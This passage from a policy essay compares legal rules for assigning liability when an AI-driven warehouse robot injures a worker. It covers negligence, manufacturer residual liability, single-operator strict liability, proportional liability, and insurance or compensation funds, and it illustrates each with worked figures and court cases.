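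Negligence gives all four companies a reason to be careful, but it can also give them a reason not to look for danger. Ramakrishnan warns that test results and logs can become evidence against the company that holds them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log what the model did, while one that releases the weights usually cannot. The need to prove causation can therefore favor releasing the weights, which is riskier. Negligence partly counteracts this because a court can treat the choice of release as careless in itself, whereas under strict liability the choice would not matter. Still, Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule solves the problem and that independent parties must check developers' safety work before accidents happen. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan had thought detailed regulation might be premature.

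### Answering for unvetted data

Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem* seeks a basis for making the developer pay. It concerns self-supervised learning, in which a model trains by predicting hidden parts of its data, without human labels. The essay distinguishes structural defects, which arise in this first training, from instructional defects, which come from fine-tuning, prompts or decisions about how to use the model. The developer would be responsible for structural defects, and the fine-tuner or deployer for instructional ones.

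The legal theory is negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. According to the essay, a developer that trains on unvetted web data entrusts that data to a process that will predictably turn it into harm. The comparison is strained because a training process is not a person. Ordinary negligence would also be enough to hold the developer liable.

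Developers could answer that everyone trains on Common Crawl, a collection of about four billion web pages, because nothing else is large enough. The essay argues that using such a collection is acceptable, but that it is careless not to check where the data came from and what is wrong with it.

The argument is strongest for robots. A model that has learned physics from video may wrongly predict how easily glass breaks or how far a vehicle travels before it stops. The essay treats such an error as a design defect if the developer could have found it by testing the model before licensing it. If the warehouse developer's model wrongly predicted how long a moving arm takes to stop, the later companies might never notice, and it would be fair for the developer to pay.

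However, a court can use the rule only if it knows whether the fault is structural. Even a little fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards, although the essay assumes that a fine-tuner can adjust a model only at the margins. A fast movement could therefore come from either stage of training, and only a swap test of the base model could show which. If nobody can run that test, the worker can rely only on the recorded instructional faults, and the other three companies pay.

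The essay would also protect careful developers. A developer that documents a list of controls on its training data would be presumed not negligent, though the injured person could rebut this. The presumption would encourage developers to keep better records, which a court could check without understanding the model's weights. But the list mainly covers data origin, poisoning, privacy and licences, so a developer could complete every item without testing how a robot running its model moves near a person.

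### The manufacturer pays for careful accidents

*Liability for Robots* proposes "manufacturer residual liability", under which the manufacturer pays if neither the operator nor the injured person was careless, even if the robot had no defect. If the operator was careless, the operator pays. If only the injured person was careless, that person bears the loss.

The expected loss in its model is

(wz / r) × p(x, y) × L

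Here w and z are the activity levels of the operator and the potential victim, x and y are their levels of care, p is the chance of an accident, L is the loss it causes, and r is what the manufacturer spends on safety research. If the manufacturer has to pay for every accident that happens despite both parties taking care, it will minimise its total cost, r + wzpL/r, by choosing r = √(wzpL).

If wzpL is 10¹⁰, for example, the manufacturer spends 100,000 euros on research and expects to pay 100,000 in damages. Spending half or twice as much on research would raise its total expected cost from 200,000 to 250,000 euros. Spending 100,000 euros on research is also best for society, because the manufacturer bears the whole remaining loss. The operator and the worker stay careful because carelessness would transfer the loss to them.

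They may use robots too much, though, because neither pays for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. The paper's solution is a fee for each mile or hour of use, which manufacturers could charge because robots can record their own use.

The rule needs very little technical attribution, because a court only has to judge whether the people involved behaved carefully, which it can do without examining the model's internals. But the paper treats the manufacturer as a single company and leaves the division of liability among several companies to later research. In the warehouse, the integrator would be the obvious company to pay, and the developer's and fine-tuner's incentives would depend on their contracts with it.

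The rule also produces a harsh result in the invented accident. If typing "without stopping" was careless, the operator pays the full 1,000,000 euros and the integrator pays nothing, even though the integrator set the speed limit too high. *Liability for Robots* would leave outright malfunctions to product liability, so the integrator might still have to pay for its setting, but then the court must again decide what caused the collision. Manufacturers also benefit whenever a court finds an operator careless, so they have a reason to write instructions that operators in a busy warehouse cannot follow.

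### One company pays first

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament (Bertolini, 2025), proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems. A single operator, the business that controls the system and profits from using it, would pay. It could avoid liability only in exceptional circumstances beyond its control, or perhaps if the injured person had been totally reckless. It would insure itself, build the premium into its prices and claim against its suppliers if that seemed worthwhile.

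Bertolini argues that making several companies liable together would not be enough, because a court can make a company share a debt only if that company is already liable. In the textbook case, two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a man, but both hunters did the same dangerous thing. An accident with AI is more like finding a man dead in the woods without knowing whether a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch killed him. Lawmakers could still make every company in the chain strictly liable, but then each would insure against the same accidents, and customers would pay for several policies when one would be enough.

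The European Parliament proposed something similar in 2020, with compulsory insurance, but its definition of an operator could cover several companies. It also capped compensation for death and injury at 2 million euros per accident. The warehouse worker would have received full compensation, but if the robot had injured four people that badly, each would have received half as much. Bertolini rejects both the broad definition and the cap.

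Under Bertolini's rule, the warehouse operator would pay the worker, who would need no technical evidence. But the rule would have to override employers' protection from lawsuits by their own staff, or leave those employees to workers' compensation. It also may not cover the warehouse robot, whose AI might not count as high-risk. Bertolini points out that of two similar robots with obstacle-avoidance AI, only one may need the outside assessment on which that label depends. One injured worker could then be compensated under the rule while the other had to sue, which would be hard to justify.

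There is also no bill to which the proposal could be added. Bertolini wanted to rewrite the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has withdrawn. On 3 December 2025 the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* (2025).

Britain has adopted part of the idea for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is coming into force in stages, requires a company, such as the carmaker or the driving software developer, to answer to the regulator for whether the car continues to drive safely and legally. This company is called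 the authorised self-driving entity. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

In Britain, the insurer pays and the authorised entity has to fix the problem, whereas Bertolini gives both jobs to one company. Separating them makes it harder to blame the driver for failures the driver had little control over. Neither Act covers warehouse robots, but a similar law for them would probably name the integrator, because it can test the whole machine. The integrator would then have good reason to demand test results from its suppliers and to restrict what operators can type.

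### Paying by probability

A court could also make each company pay in proportion to the chance that it caused the harm. The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which Ramakrishnan cites. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer but could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

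Proportional liability prevents a situation in which no company pays because nobody can prove which one caused the harm. Suppose a robot whose unlabelled base model has a dangerous defect causes a worker a loss of 1 million euros, and the chances that the model came from three developers are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. If the worker has to show that a particular developer was more likely than not the source, none of them pays, although one of them certainly supplied the model. Under proportional liability, they pay 400,000, 350,000 and 250,000 euros. Two of them are then paying for harm they did not cause, but over many accidents each developer pays roughly for the harm its own models do, as long as the percentages are right.

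Market-share liability works less well for companies that contribute different layers of a system. The DES manufacturers sold the same drug, so market shares were a reasonable guide to who had supplied it. The warehouse robot has one known fine-tuner and one known integrator, and their market shares do not help establish which fault caused the harm.

Even with the replays, the chances overlap. The minimum chances that repairing each fault would have prevented the accident add up to 225 per cent, so if each company paid its percentage of the loss, the worker would receive 2,250,000 euros. Scaling the payments down to the actual loss gives 389,000 euros for the fine-tuner, 333,000 for the operator and 278,000 for the integrator. These figures are close to the Shapley shares, but the only reason for the scaling is to make the payments add up to the loss. The percentages cannot be calculated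 without replays, so this proposal depends more on technical attribution than any of the others.

Britain also found that the method can leave injured people without full compensation. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer who had exposed a worker to asbestos owed only its own share of the damages. Many of those employers no longer existed, so their shares went unpaid. Within three months, Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue in the case.

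### Insurance and funds

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares liability with two alternatives for AI agents. One gives companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept audits and disclose what they do. The other is a no-fault scheme that pays injured people quickly without deciding who was to blame. Haykel favours looking for ways to combine these approaches, since each has a different purpose.

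Since 1974, New Zealand has had a public scheme that covers accidental injuries whoever caused them. In return, people generally cannot sue for compensation. A fund for robot accidents could work the same way and pay the warehouse worker without any finding about the model. If there were one such accident a year for every 10,000 robots, an annual levy of 100 euros per robot would cover it.

A flat levy gives nobody a reason to make robots safer. The fine-tuner would pay the same, or nothing, whether or not its training recordings included examples of slowing down near people. A fund could instead charge more for dangerous software, which it can identify more easily than a court can because it can compare thousands of robots. If robots with one company's fine-tuning hit people three times as often as similar robots, the fund can raise that company's levy without proving what caused any single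 collision.

Serious accidents are far too rare for a fair comparison. At one accident a year per 10,000 robots, a fine-tuner with 500 robots in use would expect one accident in twenty years. The fund would have to use near misses and emergency stops instead, so it would need logs from robots that had not hurt anyone.

Compulsory insurance keeps more pressure on individual companies, because an insurer can inspect the robot and set the premium accordingly. It also protects the worker if the liable company goes bankrupt. But it only guarantees payment, so another rule is still needed to determine whose policy pays.

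### What happens to everyone else's care

A single payer or a fund can compensate the worker quickly, but the other companies then pay only what the payer recovers from them. Suppose the warehouse robot has a 10 per cent chance of causing this accident during its working life, and that recordings at ordinary speed would cost the fine-tuner an extra 20,000 euros and free it from any later claim. In the replays, those recordings cut collisions by seven-eighths, which would save 87,500 euros in expected damages.

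If the payer could always recover the fine-tuner's Shapley share of 408,000 euros, the fine-tuner would expect to pay 40,800 euros and would buy the better recordings. If the payer recovered the share less than about half the time, keeping the fast recordings would be cheaper. If a contract capped the fine-tuner's liability at 100,000 euros, it would expect to pay at most 10,000 euros and would keep the fast recordings even if recovery always succeeded.

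Bertolini would not be very worried by this. He finds no evidence that product liability makes companies invest more in safety, and expects safety regulation and reputation to do so instead. The economic model in *Liability for Robots* assumes that liability does increase this investment. Bertolini may well be right about the integrator, because regulators inspect its machines and customers know its name. But EU safety law hardly covers the fine-tuner, which few people outside the industry will have heard of, so recourse may be its only serious financial pressure to invest in safety.

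To recover the money from another party, the payer needs the same evidence of cause that the injured worker lacked. But the payer is better placed to look for it, since it has engineers and can require access to logs in its contracts. Bertolini adds that a company facing many claims over the same malfunction can combine them into one action against its supplier. That would help if the defect is in a widely used base model, but less if the fault comes from a standing prompt used in one warehouse.

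Lawmakers could also make recourse easier to win. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* describes a suggestion from the European Parliament's research service that the law should presume equal liability among the companies in an AI supply chain. Each of the four warehouse companies would then owe 250,000 euros unless it could prove that it should pay less. The presumption would be most useful for its effect on the developer, which holds the base model and the training records and would have a reason to build the corrected model that a swap test needs. The presumption is crude, however, and a company could reduce its share by adding suppliers, since five companies would owe only 200,000 euros each.

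The research service also suggested banning contract terms that waive or significantly change the right of recourse. Such a ban could remove the fine-tuner's 100,000-euro cap. The EU's new product liability rules, by contrast, allow customers of small software makers to waive that right.
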